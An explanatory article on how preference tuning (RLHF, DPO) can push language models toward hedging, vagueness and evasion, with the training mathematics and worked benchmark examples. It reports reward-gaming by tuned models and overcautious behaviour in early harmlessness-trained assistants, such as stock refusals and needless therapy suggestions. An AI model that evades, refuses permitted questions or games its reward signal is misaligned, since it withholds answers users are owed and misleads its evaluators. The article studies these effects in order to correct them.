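# How preference tuning can teach language models to hedge instead of answer

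## What preference tuning optimises and what counts as hedging

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, has people or another model mark the better one in each pair, and adjusts the language model to make responses like the better ones more probable. The method is popular partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But the training signal is a rater's choice, and a rater can prefer a response that sounds careful to one that answers the question. A model tuned on enough such choices may give vaguer answers, or none, to questions it used to get right.

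*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, contains an example of a hedged reply. The question is how many years the character Burt spent in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*, and the reference answer is seven. One reply said that Burt had clearly been there for a very long time and had become chief of the department, but that in the show "a precise number of years isn't provided".

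A rater with the answer key immediately picks "Seven years", but one without it has to compare a bare number with a polite paragraph that mentions Burt's rank and retirement, and might well pick the paragraph. If the reference answer is right, the paragraph's one checkable claim is also false, because the number does exist. The case for the paragraph would be stronger if the direct reply had been "Nine years".

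Automated raters can also favour hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found that judge models scored the same claims higher after the researchers had added hedges and stock phrases. Some rubrics reward hedging by design. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a judge awards up to four points for it, but none for filler that doesn't actually limit certainty. Training can also push models towards confidence. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists "verbose, confident-sounding answers" among the ways a model can game its training signal, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured decisiveness over admitting uncertainty. So preference tuning has no built-in bias towards hedging or confidence, and amplifies whichever tendency the preference pairs contain.

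### From a rater's choice to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. This product becomes tiny as responses get longer, so researchers use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and natural log-probability −4.6.

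Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before preference tuning. The developer collects good responses and trains the model to raise their log-probability, which gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid. A preference pair contains a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y<sub>w</sub>* to imitate, and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* to avoid.

To train on such pairs, the developer needs a way from choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

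$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Because only the difference counts, a reward has no absolute meaning. Even if both replies to a prompt are useless, one still counts as the preferred reply. If raters pick the evasive reply to some question six times in ten, its reward is about 0.41 higher than the direct reply's, whatever their reasons.

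In the older form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a separate reward model to the choices and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well on it. A fitted reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text it was fitted to, so the developer also charges the language model for moving away from its starting point:

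$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model being tuned and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each response sampled from the tuned model, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the models are identical. If the reference model splits its replies 80 to 20 between a direct and an evasive one, and the tuned model splits them evenly, the divergence is 0.22. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

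This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and rescales by *Z(x)* so that they sum to one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. A small β therefore greatly amplifies the raters' preference. Suppose only two replies are possible, the reference model gives the evasive one 20% of the time, and raters favour it six times in ten. At β = 0.1 the odds of evasion grow by a factor of 1.5<sup>10</sup>, about 58, and the optimal model evades 94% of the time. At β = 1 it would evade 27% of the time. In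 theory, then, a mild preference for caution among raters can make a model evade almost every time, but actual training stops well short of this optimum. When Chen and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than a tenth of the pairs it had initially ranked in the wrong order had switched by the point of lowest validation loss.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. Their method goes by the initials DPO. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that would be optimal for it:

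$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is *Z(x)*, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, and so *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from four log-probabilities. Write ρ(*y*) for the log-ratio of a response: its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

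$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward: the score the loss assigns to a response, computed from the model's own probabilities. (Some later losses, SimPO among them, drop the reference model from this score.)

In an example with β = 0.1, training has moved the log-ratio from 0 to +2 for the chosen response and from 0 to −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The pair also has less influence on the model's updates, because DPO weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong order,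 which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378.

Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would produce the same margin and the same loss. The chosen response would then be less likely than before tuning, and the probability it lost would have gone to other responses, possibly ones that no rater saw. Chen and colleagues mention several reports of this in DPO training. The formula doesn't determine whether those other responses answer the question.

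### A chain of proxies

A proxy is a measurable signal that training optimises in place of the quality the developer wants. DPO involves several, one standing on another.

The preference label is a proxy for quality. It records which of two responses a person preferred, given their knowledge and patience, but not why they preferred it. A response chosen because it was correct therefore gets the same label as one chosen because it sounded modest.

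The implicit reward is in turn a stand-in for the label, and a rather poor one on new pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO. Its implicit reward scored the preferred response higher in 55.4% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A dedicated reward model of the same size reached 70.0%. The two models started from different models and used different training data, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also treats it as established that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones.

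During training, developers watch ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. (Chen and colleagues call this reward accuracy, and use "ranking accuracy" for a comparison of raw probabilities.) It is used as a proxy for how good the model's responses are, but the two are only loosely related. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with win rate, the share of contests in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response, and found little or no correlation for DPO. Chen and colleagues, using raw probabilities, found that accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but that accuracy later kept rising while win rate fell.

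Ranking accuracy measures how a model orders two existing texts, whereas generation depends on its probabilities over all texts. A model can order every held-out pair correctly and still put most of its probability on a third kind of reply that appears in none of the pairs. Win rate avoids this problem because it is measured on replies the model writes, but it has the same weakness as the preference labels, because a judge who likes hedged replies will favour them here as well.

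Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy still improves while true quality stalls or falls. The standard demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and declined, even as the proxy score kept rising. In their set-up, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that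 the divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raises the limit by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) showed that losses such as DPO produce the same rise and fall without a separate reward model.

None of these experiments measured hedging. A gold score is a single number, so a drop in it doesn't distinguish between responses that may have become vaguer, longer or plainly wrong.

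### Kinds of hedging, and things that resemble it

Linguists have studied hedges since George Lakoff's work in 1973. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on that tradition, in which a hedge makes a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy and lets a speaker show how committed they are to it. On this view, a hedge needs a claim to modify. Researchers who study language models often also use the word for replies that contain no claim.

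The table shows invented replies to the *Severance* question and the grade each would receive under Haas and colleagues' instructions for their automatic grader.

| Reply | Kind | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven years." | Direct answer | Correct |
| "Seven years, I think, but I'm not certain." | Hedged answer | Correct |
| "Nine years, I think, but I'm not certain." | Hedged answer | Incorrect |
| "It was six, seven or eight years." | Evasion | Not attempted |
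| "He was there for a very long time." | Evasion | Not attempted |
| "I can't discuss that programme." | Refusal | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Open abstention | Not attempted |

Under these rules, hedging in the strict sense does not change the grade of a reply that commits to an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The grader treats a list of candidates as no attempt, because otherwise a model could score by naming every plausible answer.

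Hedging is calibrated when cautious words appear where errors are more likely, and to about the degree that the words suggest. It is uninformative when the same words appear at the same rate on right and wrong answers. Telling the two apart takes many replies and an answer key. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports this comparison for a set of recent models. Their hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge carried a little information, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Using the degree of hedging to sort wrong answers from right ones gave a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' wrong answers contained hedges about as often when the question lacked a necessary detail as when it was complete. Training hedges away would therefore remove a weak and unreliable signal of error.

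An evasive response appears to engage with a question or task but leaves out the answer or the work, whereas a refusal openly declines. The two also differ in tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models turn down requests, found no hedging in the refusals it coded, and the models declined with apparent certainty. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out some alternative to the request in 67% of its refusals, which comes close to evasion.

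A reply is an abstention if it contains no answer that a grader can score, whatever led the model to produce it. "I don't know" is an abstention, and so are a refusal and a fluent paragraph about Burt's long career. Even abstentions that openly decline to answer vary in how informative they are. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions, of which 59% cited a lack of time or effort and 14% described reasoning that had got stuck. A reader learns something about the problem from a description of where the reasoning got stuck, but very little from a claim that time or effort was lacking.

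Published papers do not use these distinctions consistently, so readers comparing numbers across papers have to check the definitions. *RefusalBench* (2025) uses "selective refusal" for declining to answer when the supplied documents are defective, which other researchers would call abstention. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, counts a reply as a clean refusal if it contains a phrase meaning "cannot be confirmed" and has fewer than 400 characters. A longer reply with the same phrase counts as a hedge. The automated judge's separate abstention field matched human verdicts on refusal in only 45 of 80 cases. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a "hedging rate" for each model, defined as the share of questions it did not attempt, so a model that writes "perhaps" before every answer could have a hedging rate of zero.

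*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses "hedging" in the gambler's sense of protecting against a loss, which has nothing to do with wording. Its HedgeTune algorithm limits how hard a system selects for a high proxy reward when choosing among sampled responses, in case the proxy is wrong. HedgeTune is a remedy for over-optimisation, and a search for papers on "hedging" and "reward" will return it alongside papers on the problem.

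### Overall accuracy has two factors

Suppose a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong, and abstains on *a*. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) defines overall accuracy as *c*/(*c*+*i*+*a*) and accuracy when answered as *c*/(*c*+*i*). The answer rate, the share of questions on which the model commits to a scorable answer, is (*c*+*i*)/(*c*+*i*+*a*). It follows that

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{accuracy when answered}$$

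This is arithmetic and holds for any model on any test, provided that every reply falls into one of the three classes. It can change how a result should be read. In the September 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%, but nearly all of that gap comes from how often each model answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.9% of those right, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right. These figures don't show how many of the remaining questions Claude Opus 4 would have got right, since a model may well abstain on the harder ones.

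The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the closed-book questions in the test by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on overall accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 left 13.3% of the questions unattempted, compared with 1.9% for o3, and had the higher accuracy on the questions it answered, 64.3% to 58.2%. Cheng and colleagues observe that overall accuracy makes guessing the best strategy, while accuracy when answered encourages abstaining. Many benchmarks therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2*c*/(2*c*+2*i*+*a*) for *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions. A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention, so this score still favours abstaining over answering wrongly, but less strongly than accuracy when answered does.

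Neither comparison shows what preference tuning did to these models, because each is between different models. Measuring its effect requires both factors for the same model before and after tuning. For example, suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, then abstains on 25 of them after tuning. If it would have got all 25 wrong, overall accuracy stays at 60% and accuracy when answered rises to 80%. If it abstains at random, overall accuracy drops to about 45% and accuracy when answered stays near 60%, so tuning has removed about 15 correct answers without making the remaining ones more reliable.

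## Choosing preference pairs: when labels reward hedging and when they reward confidence

A developer can check preference pairs for a bias towards hedging before choosing a loss or training anything. The most direct evidence that a model can learn this bias from labels comes from multimodal models, which answer questions about images in text. Liang and colleagues traced hedging from the scores given by automated judges, to the pairs built from those scores, to the behaviour of a model tuned on the pairs.

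### From a judge's scores to a model's habits

The experiment started with 96 replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, to questions from MMHal-Bench, a test for hallucination (here, describing things that are not in the image). Ten fixed rules then changed the style of each reply. Eight hedged its assertions, for example by changing "there is X" to "there appears to be X". Another added "Based on the visual information in the image" to the start, and the last added a sentence of filler to the end. The reply "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty" became three sentences saying that no one appears to be sitting on the bench, that the bench appears to be empty, and that the image captures the moment with clarity.

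None of the edits added a claim about the picture, but all three judge models gave the edited replies higher average scores. The gain was 0.20 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.17 each for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, from starting averages between 2.13 and 2.38. Out of 96 replies, Claude Opus 5 flagged only one fewer as hallucinated after the edits, and the other two judges each flagged only three fewer. Because the edits were applied together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hedges rather than the opener, the filler or the extra length.

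The second stage removes some of this doubt, because it compares replies of similar length. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, rated the replies of 12 multimodal models to image prompts. Liang and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the two replies differed by at most 15% in word count. The preferred replies contained 2,664 hedging expressions, 1.48 times the 1,794 in the rejected replies. Most of this excess came from replies with several hedges, since the share of replies with at least one differed less, at 60.6% for preferred replies and 55.5% for rejected ones. "Appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common in preferred replies, but "might be" was only 1.15 times as common. This is a correlation, and GPT-4V may have been rewarding something that goes along with hedging. For example, the list of hedges includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which people use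 when they interpret a scene rather than just list its contents.

The third stage trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on judge-labelled pairs. Across three benchmarks, the trained model produced 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before. The share of replies with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on AMBER and from 77% to 100% on Object HalBench, two tests that compare the objects in a model's description with those in the image. On MMHal-Bench it rose from 11% to 55%. These are raw counts, so longer replies could account for part of the increase.

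However, the tuned models' descriptions did not get worse on every measure. In the table, the hallucination columns give the share of replies that mention an object not in the image, and coverage is the share of the image's content that the model mentioned. "Grounding" refers to Liang and colleagues' own labels.

| Model | Labels used for DPO | Hallucination, AMBER | Hallucination, Object HalBench | Coverage, AMBER |
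|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None (untuned) | 35.6% | 52.7% | 51.8% |
| | Judge | 32.7% | 43.7% | 54.3% |
| | Grounding | 17.2% | 18.7% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None (untuned) | 30.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| | Judge | 33.6% | 41.3% | 54.8% |
| | Grounding | 17.9% | 26.7% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | None (untuned) | 62.4% | 27.0% | 71.2% |
| | Judge | 63.2% | 30.3% | 71.2% |
| | Grounding | 57.4% | 21.0% | 72.5% |

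With judge labels, the smaller LLaVA model hedged more, hallucinated less and mentioned more of what was in the image. The larger one also improved, except on AMBER's hallucination rate, while InternVL3 got slightly worse. By definition, the hallucination and coverage scores treat "there appears to be a bottle" and "there is a bottle" alike, so the hedges themselves should not have improved them. The result is good evidence that labels can teach hedging in the strict sense, but it isn't evidence of evasion. We also can't tell from the hedge counts whether the new hedges fell on the doubtful objects, where they would be useful to a reader.

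Liang and colleagues' remedy replaces the labels and leaves DPO alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a short list of active features from a dictionary of many thousands. They divided the dictionary into three banks: one that only image tokens can activate, one that only text tokens can activate, and one open to both. Patterns of wording such as hedges tend to end up in the text bank, and concepts such as "zebra" in the shared one. The grounding score of a reply uses only the shared bank:

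$$\text{grounding} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

Here *S<sub>T</sub>* is the set of shared features that the reply activates, and *S<sub>V</sub>* is the set that the image activates. If a reply activates 40 shared features and the image also activates 30 of them, the score is 0.75. The reply with the higher score is labeled as chosen. Under these labels, chosen replies contained 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected replies, so the preference for hedging had almost disappeared.

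Hallucination fell sharply in both LLaVA models, but so did coverage, to below its level before tuning. Coverage is much like the answer rate in question answering, since a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. Liang and colleagues attribute the lost coverage to length differences between the replies in VLFeedback pairs, and report that their labels keep their advantage when they compare models at equal coverage. In a further experiment, each model generated its own candidate replies, which differed less in length. Grounding labels then gave less hallucination and slightly more coverage than judge labels in all three models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate was 23.8% with grounding labels and 28.7% with judge labels, and coverage was 51.0% and 50.8%.

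### Vagueness without hedge words

A reply can also avoid commitment without containing a hedge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two replies to a question about the benefits of exercise. The specific reply mentions less visceral fat and a lower risk of diabetes, while the vague one uses phrases such as "supports health" and "enhances well-being". Every phrase in the vague reply is a flat assertion, so counting hedges would not detect its vagueness.

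To test whether reward models score answers higher for being vague, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in little else. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be broader and less detailed, and rewrote that vague version to be concrete, at about the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, because rewriting leaves traces of its own that might affect a reward model's scores.

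Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, chose the vague version about 61% of the time. People chose it much less often, and the majority vote of three raters disagreed with the reward models on more than half of the pairs. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vagueness more than people did. In the same experiment with technical jargon, reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time.

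There are two reasons for caution about the vagueness result. The questions required expert knowledge, so the researchers rated these pairs themselves, knowing what the experiment was about. And the instruction for the vague rewrite asked for a broad overview, so the reward models may have given high scores for breadth, despite the lack of detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify. That would fit the paragraph about Burt's long career, where most of the sentences are hard to falsify, but they did not test the explanation.

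To correct the preference for vagueness, they add training pairs in which the vague reply is the rejected one. They select existing pairs in which neither reply is vague, have GPT-4o make the rejected reply vague, and train the reward model to prefer the original chosen reply over this new version. With 1,000 such pairs, the preference for vagueness dropped by about 30 percentage points and disagreement with human raters by about 23, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. When they trained on pairs targeting vagueness, length and jargon together, reward models chose the vague version 38.5% of the time, down from about 61%.

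The vague reply in each new pair was already the worse one, so a reward model could learn that vague replies tend to be bad without learning to prefer a specific reply over a vague one of equal quality. The method can also overcorrect. When it was applied to flattery and list formatting, reward models agreed slightly less with people about those features, because they had not favored either more than people did. All these results concern reward models, and a language model tuned with a repaired one might still learn other ways to be vague.

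### How much of the label sits in the opening

A label applies to a whole reply, but a model can apparently learn most of the preference from the reply's opening. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both replies in every pair to an opening fraction and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. A reward model trained on full replies from the Skywork collection scored 75.9% on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two replies. Training on only the first 40% of each reply gave 76.4%, and training on the first quarter gave 69.9%. Cutting replies in half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2% on a second collection and lowered it from 73.9% to 73.3% on a third.

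DPO gave similar results. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B on full replies raised its length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, and tuning on only the first half of each reply raised it to 25.2%. One tuned model, compared token by token with its reference model, differed mainly in the first tokens of a reply.

Accuracy shifted more in individual domains than the overall scores show. For the reward model trained on 40% of each Skywork reply, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. So the rest of each reply contains information, but in some domains training on it seems to have hurt accuracy more than it helped.

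This matters for hedging because models often put disclaimers and refusals in the opening, which shapes the rest of the reply. Openings frequently contain the answer too. In Qi and colleagues' example, about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, the first sentences are enough to tell which reply is right. But when a reply gives its answer only at the end, the first 40% omits it, so a reward model trained on that portion must learn from the approach or the tone. Qi and colleagues did not compare hedged openings with direct ones, so their experiments support an argument about where a bias towards hedging could enter but are not evidence that it does.

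### How harmlessness labels produced evasive assistants

Anthropic had already encountered labels that rewarded giving no answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers produced the training data in two separate tasks. For helpfulness, they chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which the model was then trained to avoid.

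According to the paper, replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Choosing the more harmful reply in each pair made the problem worse, because it gave the model many examples of what to avoid but little indication of what an excellent reply to a harmful request might be, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels also conflicted directly, and reward models trained on only one set did significantly worse than chance on the other. As a partial fix, the developers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

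Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with 182,831 comparisons made by a language model, which judged pairs of replies using a short list of written principles. Only the helpfulness labels still came from humans. Before this stage, the model also learned from harmful replies that it had criticised and revised. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and usually engaged with hostile prompts and explained its objections.

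The instructions to human evaluators changed as well. When two replies were equally harmless, crowdworkers comparing the finished models now had to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one over the more evasive one. By this standard, the older type of assistant, which still learned from the old labels, became *less* harmless late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming steadily more evasive, which the old labels encouraged. If so, the change of instructions caused this over-optimisation, because the model kept improving by the preferences of the raters who had labelled its data while getting worse by those of the raters who evaluated it.

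The results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the new assistant also had the extra revision stage. Models trained on the new labels for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

### Labels that reward confidence

Other research has found the opposite bias, in both people and reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) distinguishes weakeners, which express uncertainty, from strengtheners, which express certainty. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with strengtheners 0.82, and it scored weakeners lower still. Human raters also marked down weakeners, but they did not favor strengtheners, which were slightly more common in rejected replies than in chosen ones. Labels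 like these should teach a model to make plain statements, but the models tuned with RLHF went further and used more strengtheners than weakeners. Base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more weakeners.

Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which credits the general finding to earlier work by Leng and colleagues, sets out how rewards *should* depend on correctness and uncertainty. Write *C* for a correct answer, *I* for an incorrect one and *U* for an added expression of uncertainty. Then

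$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

On this view, a hedge should lower the reward for a right answer and raise it for a wrong one. Actual reward models fell well short of this. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not entirely sure".

The paper also tests a correction based on a direction in a reward model's internal activations that represents hedging. With the correction, reward models recognised more of the hedged correct answers and more strongly preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones. But they also preferred uncertainty over directness more generally, though less so where the model's uncertainty was low. Anyone correcting a bias against hedging therefore has to check that the correction hasn't introduced a bias towards it.

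Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, measured how preference tuning affects a model's recognition of its own mistakes, which neither of the papers above shows. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO in two ways and tested it on school mathematics problems. In the forward condition, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, with the correct one marked as preferred. In the backward condition, each pair contained two checks of a proposed answer, one ending in the right verdict and one in the wrong verdict. At test time, every model solved a problem and then checked its own answer, ending with PASS or FAIL.

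Before tuning, the model flagged 67.8% of its wrong answers. It flagged 44.7% after forward training and 46.3% after backward training, even though the backward pairs were meant to teach it to flag wrong answers. The percentages and sample sizes that Nikazad and Ramanujan give correspond to the following counts.

| | Before tuning | Forward pairs | Backward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 350 | 350 | 250 |
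| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Right answers flagged | 39 | 31 | 9 |
| Share of flags that were justified | 51% | 40% | 68% |

Because there are so few wrong answers, the margin of error on each drop is nearly 20 percentage points either way. Both drops are probably real, but they could be much smaller or larger than reported.

The two cases also differ in the last row. Both tuned models flagged fewer answers of every kind. After backward training, the remaining flags were more reliable than before, so the model had become more reluctant to reject answers without obviously getting worse at telling right from wrong. After forward training, the remaining flags were less reliable, but accuracy had also risen from 83.1% to 86.6%, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

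A FAIL verdict in a separate checking step warns the user, as a hedge in an answer does, though the two are different. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that labelling some replies as correct may make a model more confident in general. The mix of verdicts could matter too, because if most of the chosen checks ended in PASS, DPO would have made PASS more likely whatever the answer. The loss may also affect confidence, regardless of the labels.

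### Which features of the labels decide the direction

The two groups of findings are compatible, because the experiments used different hedges, tasks and raters. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation of why labels reward hedging in some cases and confidence in others is partly guesswork.

The kind of hedge is one plausible factor. Liang and colleagues inserted phrases like "appears to be", which make the scene sound uncertain. *One Bias After Another* used phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", which make the speaker sound uncertain. A judge might read the first as careful observation and the second as ignorance. If so, a model tuned on both kinds of label could learn to hedge more in one style and less in the other, and a single count of hedges would not show this.

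Whether labels reward hedging probably also depends on the task. There is no single right way to describe an image or summarize a research field, so a reply that makes safe, general claims can look thorough. For a short factual question, only the answer matters, and a hedge can only make it look weaker. Anthropic's experience suggests that instructions to raters can override either tendency. A refusal can fully satisfy the instruction "choose the less harmful reply", but not "choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies".

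 It also matters whether the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that a hedge lowers the reward of a right answer by *a* and raises the reward of a wrong answer by *b*. If a model's answer is right with probability *p*, hedging changes its expected reward by

$$-a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is below *b*/(*a*+*b*). With *a* = *b* = 1, raters prefer the plain version of a right answer 73% of the time and the hedged version of a wrong answer equally often. Hedging then pays only when the answer is more likely wrong than right, so a model that can estimate its own chances has a reason to hedge selectively. Raters who can't tell right from wrong give a hedge the same bonus or penalty in both cases. The probability *p* then drops out, and hedging pays either always or never. Labels of this kind can change how much a model hedges, but they can't teach it when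 to.

The share of labels that favour abstention also matters, though its effect can depend on the training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes to answer questions about a passage. In the contaminated part of the data, the chosen reply was always "no answer". Raising contamination from 10% to 90% lowered average accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO (a loss that learns from replies marked individually as good or bad), and only from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO.

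Lighter training may explain some of DPO's robustness. DPO ran for one pass over the data, while supervised fine-tuning ran for three at nearly seven times the learning rate. Model size also mattered. With KTO, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 6.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 34.1% to 31.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures don't measure how many of the lost correct answers became abstentions.

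### Auditing the pairs

A developer can check a preference dataset for these biases with a sample of pairs and, for some of the prompts, an answer key. Counting hedges is the easiest first step. Longer replies have more room for hedges, so the count should cover only pairs of similar length, and Liang and colleagues' 15% limit is a reasonable choice. It helps to fix the list of hedges in advance and to count "I'm not sure" separately from "appears to be".

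A ratio of total hedge counts can mislead, because a few replies full of hedges may dominate it. A more reliable measure is how often the more hedged reply was chosen, counting only pairs in which one reply has more hedges than the other. If hedging and choice were unrelated, this would be about 50%. With 400 such pairs the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 52% could easily be chance, but 57% probably isn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar comparison for list formatting in a sample of 2,500 training examples. When only one reply was a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

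The auditor separately records whether each reply commits to an answer that a grader could score, because a reply can be vague without containing a hedge, as in "He was there for a very long time." Automated judges can do most of this checking, but they often misclassify abstentions, so a person should read a sample of their judgments.

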